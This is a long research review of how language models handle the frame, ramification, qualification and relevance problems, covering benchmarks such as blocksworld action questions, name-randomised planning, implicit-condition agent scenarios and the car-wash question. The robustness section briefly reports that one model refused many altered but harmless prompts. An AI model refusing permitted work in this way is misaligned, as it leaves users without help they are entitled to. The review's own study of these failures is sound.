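Both sides can accept that a language model will answer yes when asked whether a bomb on a wagon moves with the wagon, so researchers need other tests to distinguish the stronger versions of the claim from the critics' position.

| Test | If the stronger claims are right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Reword or translate a question, or add irrelevant details | The answer and the confidence stay the same | Both shift with the wording |
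| Set a task that depends on a fact nobody has pointed out | The model uses the fact about as reliably as it states it when asked | The model states the fact when asked but often overlooks it in its plan |
| Change one fact | Its consequences change and unrelated facts do not | Consequences fail to follow, or unrelated answers change |
| Ask about a statement and something it entails | The entailed statement is never less probable | The probabilities often break this rule |
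| Lengthen a series of actions | The model's account of the situation stays accurate | Errors accumulate |

The two sides also expect different results from additions to a pretrained model. If pretraining alone is enough, a file of notes, a simulator or a program for Bayesian inference should improve its results very little. If Wong and colleagues are right about retrieval and coherence, such additions should help most where an agent has to combine several pieces of evidence, and least where it only has to recall the right fact. To test these predictions, researchers would have to compare the same pretrained model with and without each addition, because an old model and a new agent differ in pretraining, post-training and software.

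## Test questions about actions and their effects

The simplest way to test whether a language model can work out what an action changes is to describe a small domain in words, list a series of actions and ask what is true afterwards. A planner or logic solver computes the correct answer from a formal version of the same description, so nobody has to judge whether the model's answer sounds plausible. Most of the domains come from the International Planning Competition, where researchers compare programs that search for plans. The formal versions are in PDDL, the planning community's standard language for describing actions.

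### A question about three blocks

In the best-known domain, blocksworld, a robot hand moves blocks around a table. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, use rules that include the following:

- The hand can pick up a block if the hand is empty and the block is clear and on the table.
- The hand can unstack a block from another if the hand is empty and the upper block is clear.
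- The hand can put the block it holds on the table, or stack it on a clear block.
- A block is clear if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it.
- A block is stable if it is clear and on the table.

Suppose block A sits on block B, blocks B and C are on the table, and the hand is empty. The hand unstacks A from B and then stacks it on C. Which blocks are stable now, and can the hand pick up B?

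| | A | B | C | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | on B, clear | on the table, covered | on the table, clear, stable | empty |
| After unstacking A from B | in the hand | on the table, clear, stable | on the table, clear, stable | holding A |
| After stacking A on C | on C, clear | on the table, clear, stable | on the table, covered | empty |

B is the only stable block, and the hand can pick it up. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) examined wrong answers to questions like this and related the common mistakes to the frame, ramification and qualification problems, any of which could produce a wrong answer here.

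A model would make a frame error if it listed B anywhere other than on the table after the second action, which does not involve B. Wu and Liu saw models change the state of objects that the action did not involve.

A model would make a ramification error if it moved A correctly but left C on the list of stable blocks. The rule for stacking doesn't mention stability, so the model has to infer first that C is now covered, and then that C is no longer stable because it is covered. In Wu and Liu's example, the hand takes a block off another and puts it on the table. The model correctly identifies the moved block as clear, but fails to identify that the block underneath has become clear.

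The model would make a qualification error on the last question if it ruled out picking up B on the grounds that A has to go back on the table first, which no rule requires. Wu and Liu found that models, especially the small model GPT-4o-mini, sometimes rejected possible actions because they added preconditions of their own.

Wu and Liu's classification fits the errors only loosely. The list of conditions in blocksworld is complete by stipulation, unlike the list for McCarthy's river crossing, so adding a condition is always a mistake in this test, though it might be sensible in an everyday setting such as a kitchen. Wu and Liu also count a model's failure to change something that the action affects as a frame error, but this is a mistake about effects, not persistence. They don't report how often each kind of error occurred.

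The domain description never states that blocks stay where they are unless the hand moves them. The answer depends on this rule, so a model that answers correctly has supplied the law of inertia itself. The solver has this default built in, as a successor state axiom does. This slightly supports the claim about pretraining. Otherwise the questions test inference from stated rules. They can't show whether a model knows other unstated rules, such as that a tall stack may topple, and a model that took toppling into account would get the answer wrong.

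### Eight domains and six types of question

Handa and colleagues took Blocksworld and seven other domains from the competitions of 1998 to 2014. In Depots, trucks and hoists move crates, and in Driverlog, drivers walk to their trucks and deliver goods. In Grippers, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. In Mystery, vehicles have limited fuel and cargo space, and in Satellite, satellites have to calibrate their instruments before taking a picture. In Spanner, a man collects spanners, each of which can be used on only one nut, and in Visitall, a robot must visit every place on a grid.

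For each domain, a planner found sequences of actions that led from a starting state to a goal, and a solver computed the states along the way. Templates turned these states into questions, which a language model reworded to sound more natural. The test set has 3,498 questions about sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions. Of these, 2,195 are true-or-false, and the rest require a free-form answer, such as a complete list of properties.

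The table shows average accuracy for the six question types across the models, which were GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Question type | Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent tracking | List the properties of one object after the actions | 73.55% |
| State tracking | List all the properties of the final state | 65.63% |
| Action executability | Find the first impossible action, or list all the actions possible at the end | 58.73% |
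| Effects of actions | Work out what is true after one further action | 62.38% |
| Numerical | Give a number, such as how many actions are possible | 33.16% |
| Composite | Combine up to three of the other types | 51.19% |

Handa and colleagues report that accuracy was 17.9 percentage points lower on the last two types than on the first four. An unweighted average of the scores in the table gives a gap of 23 points, and the smaller figure apparently reflects the large number of composite questions. The score on numerical questions is hard to interpret because language models of that period were also bad at counting.

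The results for static properties, such as which places on a grid adjoin each other, are more relevant to the frame problem, because no action can change these properties and a model only has to leave them as they are. On true-or-false questions, the larger Llama model's accuracy on static properties fell from 80 per cent after one action to 67.5 per cent after 19, while its accuracy on fluents that actions change directly stayed at about 75 per cent. Handa and colleagues suggest that models overlook static properties in long sequences because no action mentions them. But the evidence is weak, because GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 85 to 83 per cent and each of these figures has a standard error of about seven points. Later models seem to have more difficulty with change than with persistence. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), seven models correctly predicted the next configuration of a simulated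 environment in at least 99 per cent of cases when an action changed nothing, but in no more than 25 per cent when it changed something.

Two further results from Handa and colleagues bear on the stronger versions of the claim. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 16 points when they put a sample of the questions in PDDL instead of ordinary English, and rose by 11 when they used the plain template sentences. The facts and rules were the same each time, so these changes fit the critics' view that models are sensitive to wording. Handa and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama model on other questions from the benchmark. Its accuracy rose by 34 points, to above GPT-4o's. The larger Llama model, without this training, was only 21 points more accurate than the smaller one had been before it. A little post-training was evidently enough to supply what the smaller model lacked.

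### When the effects are indirect

In the original PDDL, each action's definition lists all its effects. Unstacking a block, for example, makes the hand non-empty and the lower block clear. To test ramifications, Handa and colleagues added constraints between properties to the English descriptions and left the model to derive the consequences. They also invented new properties that depend on each other, up to four levels deep. In Blocksworld, whether a block is on display depends on whether the hand can paint it, which depends on whether it is stable, which depends on whether it is clear, which depends on what sits on it.

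GPT-4o answered none of the free-answer ramification questions correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained specifically for reasoning, scored 18.4 per cent. These results are from 2024, and no scores on the ramification questions appear to have been published for any model from 2025 or 2026.

These results are also less dramatic than they look. The o1-preview figure comes from seven correct answers out of 38, so the model's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 33 per cent. On true-or-false ramification questions, GPT-4o scored 81 per cent after one action and 57 per cent after 10 or 19 actions, which is little better than guessing. A free-form answer had to match a long list of properties, so a single mistake made it wrong.

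One of GPT-4o's wrong answers shows where the difficulty lay. The hand took one of seven blocks off a stack and put it on the table. In its written working, GPT-4o correctly listed the position of every block after the move. It then said two blocks were clear, although its own list had other blocks on top of them, and concluded that both were stable, paintable and on display. These errors and one other slip made nine of the 24 statements in its answer wrong. The model had handled the frame problem but failed at the first step of the ramification problem, and its later steps followed correctly from that mistake.

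Handa and colleagues found that GPT-4o often didn't mention the new properties. They suspect that the original domains were in its training data and that it was recalling the usual effects of each action. If so, knowledge from pretraining interfered with its use of the rules in the question.

### One action at a time

Wu and Liu tried to reduce such errors without training the model or adding a solver. Their method, ProRAC, uses the same language model throughout, in three stages:

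1. The model extracts the initial state S₀, the list of actions a₀, a₁, … and the query q from the question.
2. For each action in turn, the model receives the current state Sᵢ, the action aᵢ and a description of the domain. It checks whether the action's preconditions hold, then writes out the new state Sᵢ₊₁ of every object.
3. The model compares the query with the final state. It answers "true" only if every statement in q holds there.

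Each update is a separate call to the model, so the model handles one action at a time, and a question with 19 actions takes 19 calls. This is progression as logicians defined it, except that a language model computes each new state.

Wu and Liu tested ProRAC on selected questions from the benchmarks TRAC, ActionReasoningBench and *ACPBench* (2024). TRAC has short blocksworld problems, and *ACPBench* covers seven kinds of task in 13 domains, according to IBM. They left out questions that require finding a plan. The table gives simple averages of their scores for true-or-false questions, in per cent, first with a plain prompt and then with ProRAC.

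| Model | TRAC | ActionReasoningBench | ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 → 100 | 80 → 92 | 90 → 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86 → 100 | 73 → 75 | 88 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97 → 100 | 81 → 93 | 95 → 91 |

The method substantially improved the two larger models' scores on ActionReasoningBench. A prompt with two worked examples of step-by-step reasoning brought both to only 83 per cent, so asking for steps within a single answer was not enough to produce the same gains. On ACPBench the method made two of the three models worse. DeepSeek-V3's loss came entirely from questions about whether a sequence of actions is possible and reaches a goal, where its average fell from 92 to 77 per cent. The ACPBench scores are all multiples of ten, which suggests only ten questions per domain and task, so small differences there mean little.

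ProRAC also did badly in one domain, Visitall, where GPT-4o's score on state-tracking questions fell from 80 to 53 per cent. Wu and Liu blame the long list of connections between places that comes with every question. ProRAC makes the model write everything out again after each action, including these connections, which never change. McCarthy and Hayes would have recognised this problem, and McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy of updating only what the action mentions would have avoided it.

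It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the separate calls, because the prompt included indirect effects that a person had already worked out. Wu and Liu wrote a description of each domain by hand, and the one for Depots states that when a hoist lifts a crate, the hoist becomes unavailable and the surface underneath becomes clear.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) supports the idea that writing out intermediate steps matters. In the paper, a small model, Qwen3-8B, learned whether certain files were locked, and then that a lock had been switched. When it had to act at once, it mostly followed the outdated information, moving the file that was now locked in 17 cases and the file that was now unlocked in 4. When it could write out its reasoning first, it moved the locked file in 4 cases and the unlocked file in 37.

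Wu and Liu found that some of ActionReasoningBench's official answers are wrong. In one question about crates, the second action has a hoist drop a crate that it isn't holding, yet the answer key lists the whole sequence as possible. The 19 actions in that question are in alphabetical order, which suggests that a program scrambled a valid plan by sorting it. If this happened often, it would exaggerate the decline in accuracy on long sequences, since a sequence of one action can't be scrambled. Wu and Liu corrected the errors they noticed while reviewing the models' responses, but they did not check every question, so their scores may be somewhat inaccurate too.

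### Which actions are possible

Models have done worse on preconditions than on effects, at least when they have to produce the answer themselves. On free-answer questions in ActionReasoningBench, GPT-4o scored between 76 and 83 per cent on the effects of an action but 27 to 42 per cent on which actions were possible. On true-or-false questions about possible actions, it scored 67 to 93 per cent. Judging whether a proposed action is possible is evidently much easier than finding all the possible actions or the first impossible one.

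*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed answer choices of ACPBench with open questions. Even the largest models tested did poorly on most of them, and with a few exceptions, scores were below 65 per cent. Kokel and colleagues conclude that the models lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible in a given state. That is too strong as a general claim about language models, because an agent pursuing a goal needs one suitable action at each step, not a complete list of possible actions.

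*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested whether models respect preconditions when they plan and act. The paper gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a PDDL version of the task that the models could not see. One precondition was that a server must have spare capacity before the model assigns more work to it. In the offline version of the test, the model wrote a complete plan. In the online version, it worked as an agent and could either inspect the current state or change it. Any action whose preconditions did not hold ended the attempt.

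The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks offline, but the best online result was 40 per cent. The online version can't be intrinsically harder, since an agent could read the whole description, write the same plan and carry it out. Instead, the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended because a precondition did not hold, even though the rules were available in both versions. This fits the critics' prediction that a model may have access to a fact and still not use it when it acts. However, the four models include the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and success varied more between models than between prompting methods or agent designs, so a stronger model might close much of the gap.

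### Changing the names

A model that plans well for trucks and packages might be using the rules in the prompt or relying on what it learned about trucks in training. Researchers can test which by replacing words like "drive", "truck" and "Paris" with random strings while keeping the rules the same, so that knowledge about trucks no longer helps. The change doesn't affect a conventional planner, because it never used the meanings of the words.

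Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recount that on PlanBench, a planning benchmark from 2023, earlier models wrote plausible-looking plans that often failed when a program checked them, especially after renaming. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the comparison with newer models and much harder tasks. They generated 360 new tasks in eight competition domains, gave each model the PDDL description and one attempt, and checked the plans with a validation program. The models could write out their reasoning but had no tools. A later revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026.

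| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Every model did worse with random names, so familiar words help. Some of the loss may be unrelated to knowledge, since random strings are probably also harder to copy accurately. But the strongest model lost very little and nearly matched a planner that had won its category in the 2023 competition, so the model must have been inferring most of its plans from the rules it was given.

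However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone, so it could still have drawn on memories of similar problems. In the other four domains, which it never recognised, its total fell only from 141 solved tasks to 134, about the same proportion as the fall from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised. Remembering the domain therefore can't explain most of its success.

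These results are also indirect evidence that newer models can keep track of a changing state. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and each step had to be possible in the state left by the earlier ones. An average of one fatal mistake per hundred steps would have ruined most plans of that length. A good strategy can make the tracking easier, though. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table before building the stacks it needed, which leaves fewer arrangements to remember. Success at these tasks also doesn't show that the models would now pass the ramification questions that GPT-4o failed, because PDDL definitions of this kind list each action's effects in full.

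GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement is probably due to GPT-5's specific training for problems that require reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The comparison between the two OpenAI models doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because they may differ in many other ways, but it gives no support to the claim that pretraining alone is enough.

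## Tests of relevance and unstated conditions

A blocksworld question contains every rule needed to answer it. People who ask for help in daily life leave most of the conditions unstated, so a model has to identify which facts matter. Tests of this ability bear on the relevance problem, and also on the qualification problem when an action's success depends on the unstated fact.

### Ten facts about a city

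Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 models the same prompt five times each. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including that a car has broken down in the street, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, the trains are late, light rain is likely in the afternoon, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, and the mimosas are in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model must suggest a route and explain which facts affect it and which to ignore. The prompt then adds that the path near an old café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

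The addition is well chosen because it changes what is relevant. Someone walking to the library can ignore late trains until they have to catch a train.

Oka's rubric gives up to ten points for each of six qualities: selecting relevant information, building and updating a picture of the situation, logical consistency, adaptability, optimizing the route, and clarity. ChatGPT o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The nine open models, all with fewer than four billion parameters, averaged between 0 and 28. Oka concludes that some closed models are beginning to have a substantial ability to answer the frame problem.

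The scores are weak support for that conclusion. GPT-4o did all the scoring and was also one of the 13 models. Oka hid the models' names from it but did not compare its scores with human ones. GPT-4o gave 28 points to every answer from Phi 3, a small model, and 19 to every answer from a compressed version of the same model, though Oka describes the content as identical on the surface. The prompt also has no map and doesn't give the library's location, so nobody can check whether a proposed route is good.

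A more serious problem is that the model doesn't have to do the hardest part of the task. It is given ten facts and told that some of them can be ignored. Dennett's R2D1 had to draw up its own list of things to ignore, and sorting ten items that somebody else has chosen is much easier.

One comparison in Oka's results bears on the claim about pretraining. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.4 points without instruction training and 27.8 with it. But a model trained only to continue text may continue a prompt instead of answering it, so the low score does not show that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

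### Requests with something left out

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) came closer to Dennett's story by making agents look for the facts themselves. In each of its 205 scenarios, set on Apple devices, a user makes a simple request and leaves out something most people would take for granted. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose the only copy of a current project.

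Each scenario is a text file that lists the apps and settings involved, their current state, the actions available on each, hidden rules about how they behave, and a rubric. The agent sees the request and the available actions, but it can learn about the state only by taking actions, such as reading a setting. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the environment without access to the rubric. It checks whether each action is possible, updates the state and reports the result. When the agent declares it has finished, or after 50 steps, GPT-5.2 compares the agent's actions and the final state with the rubric. The agent passes only if it meets every criterion.

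In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. The agent should also change two settings that the user doesn't mention. In stereo, each earbud plays only one channel, so the agent should turn on Mono Audio, which sends the full sound to both. The phone's left-right balance is at 0.85, so the agent should move it to the centre, 0.5, or one listener will hear the podcast much more loudly than the other. Turning on Mono Audio also pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again.

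The rubric has four criteria: the colleague's AirPods are connected, Mono Audio is on, the balance is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the podcast is playing through the AirPods. One successful agent took eight steps. It listed the devices, paired the colleague's AirPods, checked which device was in use, connected the new one, read the audio settings, turned on Mono Audio, centred the balance and restarted the podcast. Across 11 models, 89 per cent of agents turned on Mono Audio, but only 11 per cent also centred the balance.

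The table gives the percentage of scenarios each model passed.

| Model | Passed | Model | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9 | GPT-5.1 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | GPT-4.1 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2 | Llama 4 Scout | 11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | GPT-OSS-20B | 9.8 |
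| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3 | Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9 |

These figures don't estimate how often an agent would overlook something in an ordinary request. When an agent passed a draft scenario, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a language model revise it so that the agent would fail. They then kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The pass rate is also stricter than a score on individual criteria, of which GPT-5.2-pro met 73 per cent on average. Giving six models a larger reasoning budget made little difference, changing their pass rates by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points.

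Many failures occurred because the agent didn't check its environment before acting. In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on for the iPhone. The sound was going to an Apple TV in the room, which has its own caption settings, and one tool call would have shown this. Agents made this mistake in 73 per cent of scenarios of this type. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues saw the same tendency in planning tasks.

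Even so, the agents had an easier task than Dennett's robots. The AirPods scenario offers 14 actions, one of which sets the balance. The scenario already reduces the phone to the parts that might matter, so a careful agent could have read every setting.

### Irrelevant text

A model can also make mistakes by using information it should ignore. Shi and colleagues reported in 2023 that irrelevant context easily distracted the language models of the time. Those models mostly answered without the long written reasoning that newer ones produce, so the study's results are now mainly of historical interest.

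Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested reasoning models from 2025 by adding an unrelated document, an unrelated chat, or misleading text written for the particular question. They removed any additions that might help with the answer. The table shows the results, in per cent, for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Model | Problem alone | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
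|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |

The two strongest models lost between three and eight points, which amounts to one or two of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The small Qwen model lost more than 20 points even when the added text had nothing to do with mathematics.

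Lee and colleagues emphasise a much larger fall, of up to 80 per cent. They found it in an 8-billion-parameter model given misleading text, and calculated it using the harmonic mean of 11 test scores, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. One of the model's scores was 0.8 per cent. With an ordinary average, the model's score falls from 48 to 27, which is still a large loss of 45 per cent.

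Irrelevant details within the problem itself are probably a better test, because they look as though they belong. *DAGGER* (2026) added such details to mathematics problems in Bangla. The accuracy of reasoning models fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, and they used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. One ordinary model's accuracy fell from 54 to 13 per cent. Details about people or things related to the subject of the problem reduced accuracy the most. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found a similar weakness in larger models. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20 per cent when problems contained two irrelevant details.

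Newer frontier models may do better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems in 13 ways, and most frontier models coped well, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often did badly. However, altering a problem's text is different from adding irrelevant facts. More relevantly, open-weight models became less accurate on later problems when they solved several unrelated ones in a row, perhaps because their earlier work distracted them.

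### Walking to the car wash

The car-wash mistake that Soru describes became widely known in February 2026, when a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away and all four recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that people discussing the post online connected the mistake with the frame problem. In this report's terms, the car's presence at the car wash is an unstated qualification that the model has to identify as relevant.

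Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, cite a test in which only five of 53 models answered the same question correctly across repeated trials. They also point out that a correct answer proves little by itself. A model might recommend driving because it has inferred that the car must be there, or because it defaults to driving as the safe answer to such questions. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish the two. A model that made the inference would now recommend walking, while one that relied on the default would still recommend driving.

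Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of this kind. In each pair, a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes an unstated condition and reverses the sensible choice. Five people judged every version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right choice for each version. The table shows how often some of the ten models, and the human raters, chose the option that fits the condition.

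| | Condition applies | Condition does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

A perfect result would be 100 per cent in the first column and 0 in the second. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it acted on nearly a fifth of the conditions that did not apply. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters, whose score is somewhat inflated because their judgements determined which pairs stayed in the set.

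The models still had the most trouble with conditions like the one in the car-wash question, where something had to be present at the destination. They chose correctly 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds of condition. For a trip across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open-weight models, and measured

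s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to walk or drive. If a model understood that the car has to be there, s should be negative at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as for the coffee shop. The car-wash question made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, which was usually too little to outweigh a short distance. Six models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving throughout, but largely because it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

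Defenders of Dreyfus could have predicted this fault. The models had learned that distance usually matters when choosing between walking and driving, and they relied on distance even when it was irrelevant. But Li and colleagues measured the probability of an immediate answer, so the models had no chance to reason in writing. The result may not hold for models that reason in writing before they answer.

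### Knowing a condition and using it

A model that overlooks a condition may not know it, or may know it and fail to use it. More training text could fix the first failure but not necessarily the second. Researchers often assume the second. *BrainBench* (2026), for example, reports an average accuracy of 40 per cent on questions like the one about the car wash and attributes the errors to knowledge that models have but do not activate. That is plausible, since a model has surely read that people drive their cars to car washes, but a low score alone can't establish it.

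Both failures probably occur in *Implicit Intelligence*. In one scenario, a device is set to Kenyan Swahili, which its captions do not support, and the rubric expects the agent to choose British English captions. Agents missed this in 88 per cent of the relevant scenarios, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede that it may test knowledge of Apple's software. Most models could probably state that an off-centre balance makes one earbud louder, but nobody tested this.

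Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one fact that distinguished them, and asked models to choose between the two names. In a simplified example, a model must choose whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 per cent across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Many errors remained even where the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. In these cases the model gave the fact when asked but did not use it to choose the name, as the critics of the stronger claims predict. However, the test covered facts about scientists, not the conditions of an action.

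Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in which a tempting option violates a practical condition. Gemini got 3.6 per cent of them wrong, GPT 8.8, Claude 16.2 and DeepSeek 36.4. The condition applied in every question, so a model that favoured the cautious option would have done well.

For the car wash, there is direct evidence from a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the model received a reasoning template called STAR along with the question. It recommended driving and mentioned that the car had to be there in 100 out of 100 trials. When the same template was part of a longer prompt taken from a working product, it did neither in any of 20 trials. The model evidently knew the condition, and whether it used that knowledge depended on the surrounding text. With a second long prompt, it mentioned the condition in 7 of 20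 trials but recommended driving in only 2 of those 7. Even writing the condition down was therefore not always enough. (A program identified these mentions by matching patterns in the text, so a few may be miscounted.)

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier on the internal state of each of two open-weight models to distinguish versions of a prompt in which the condition applied from versions in which it did not. It was right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, and they conclude that the models know the condition. But the wording of the two versions often differs by more than the fact that matters, so the classifier may have detected other differences. Their results from stating the condition are easier to interpret. Across 14 models, accuracy was between 69 and 93 per cent when the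 condition was implicit and between 86 and 97 per cent when the prompt stated it, so models can usually apply a condition once it has been pointed out.

Li and colleagues had four models list the necessary conditions before answering on their 100 pairs, and none became significantly better at distinguishing when a condition applied. GPT-5.4 missed conditions about as often as before and applied more irrelevant ones. When another prompt told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable, it acted on absent conditions 31 percentage points more often, with almost no change in how often it missed real ones. After listing a condition, a model still has to decide whether the condition applies to the situation in the question.

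## Measuring and editing what a model holds true

The interpretation of the car-wash results depends on what it means for a model to know something. A correct answer to a direct question, a pattern in the network's internal state and a sensible choice of action are different kinds of evidence, and they can conflict. A designer who relies on a model's beliefs needs to know which evidence to trust and how to change a belief that is wrong.

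### What would count as a belief

Most philosophical theories of belief require a believer to have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines these requirements separately and collects five conditions for representation from the literature. The states must carry information about the world and help to cause behaviour. Reasoning with them must follow familiar patterns, and their structure must mirror the structure of what they represent. They must also have arisen through a selection process, such as evolution or training.

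Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or describing the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The network had learned to track a changing position without anyone writing frame axioms. However, a probe may find information that a network carries but never uses, which is why the second condition matters. To test that condition, researchers change the internal state and check whether the output changes.

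Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion about whether models have dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model pursuing a goal, and they find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

Wilder, a computer scientist who writes about what he calls "LLM psychology", starts from behaviour instead. He draws on Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if we can predict it well by treating it as a roughly rational agent. A theorem by Leonard Savage makes this precise by showing that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function under some set of probabilities, which we can call its beliefs. The approach needs a standard of rationality, because any behaviour fits some combination of beliefs and aims if they are strange enough. Without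 that standard, we could explain R1's behaviour by saying it wanted to be blown up.

On this view, an agent's belief about something unknown should sum up all the information it has on the matter. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use this to test whether the probabilities a model states could be the ones it acts on. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of kidney disease, and 30 of them have it. Suppose also that the model recommends treatment for 50 of these patients, of whom 25 have the disease, while only 5 of the other 50 do. Yamin and colleagues write that such an agent must "know more than they say", because its choices reflect something about the patients that its stated probability leaves out.

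To detect this, they train two statistical models to predict the true state, one using only the stated probability and the other using both the stated probability and the agent's action. If the second predicts better, the stated probability fails the test. Passing is weaker evidence, since an agent that states random numbers and acts at random would also pass.

Wilder reports that strong language models come close to meeting such conditions on simple tasks with one unknown and a short list of possible actions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to nine models without relying on what they state. It infers a single hidden probability from a model's decisions about a case, then checks whether any decision carries information about the truth beyond that probability. The cases concern kidney disease, the identities of players in the game Werewolf, and whether an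 experiment had a positive effect.

A model that decides badly in such a test may have held a wrong belief or used a correct one poorly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two by telling the model the penalty for each kind of mistake and using tasks whose correct probabilities are known. It also cites an earlier finding that models whose stated uncertainty is well calibrated do not always act consistently with it.

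### Whether the answers hold together

A model's belief should also stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Yanai Elazar and others collected facts in several phrasings and found that models often gave inconsistent answers. Average accuracy can hide this inconsistency. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), GPT-2 XL scored 22.2 per cent on 10,000 factual questions and 21.3 per cent on paraphrases of them. The scores are close, but the model may not have answered the same questions correctly each time.

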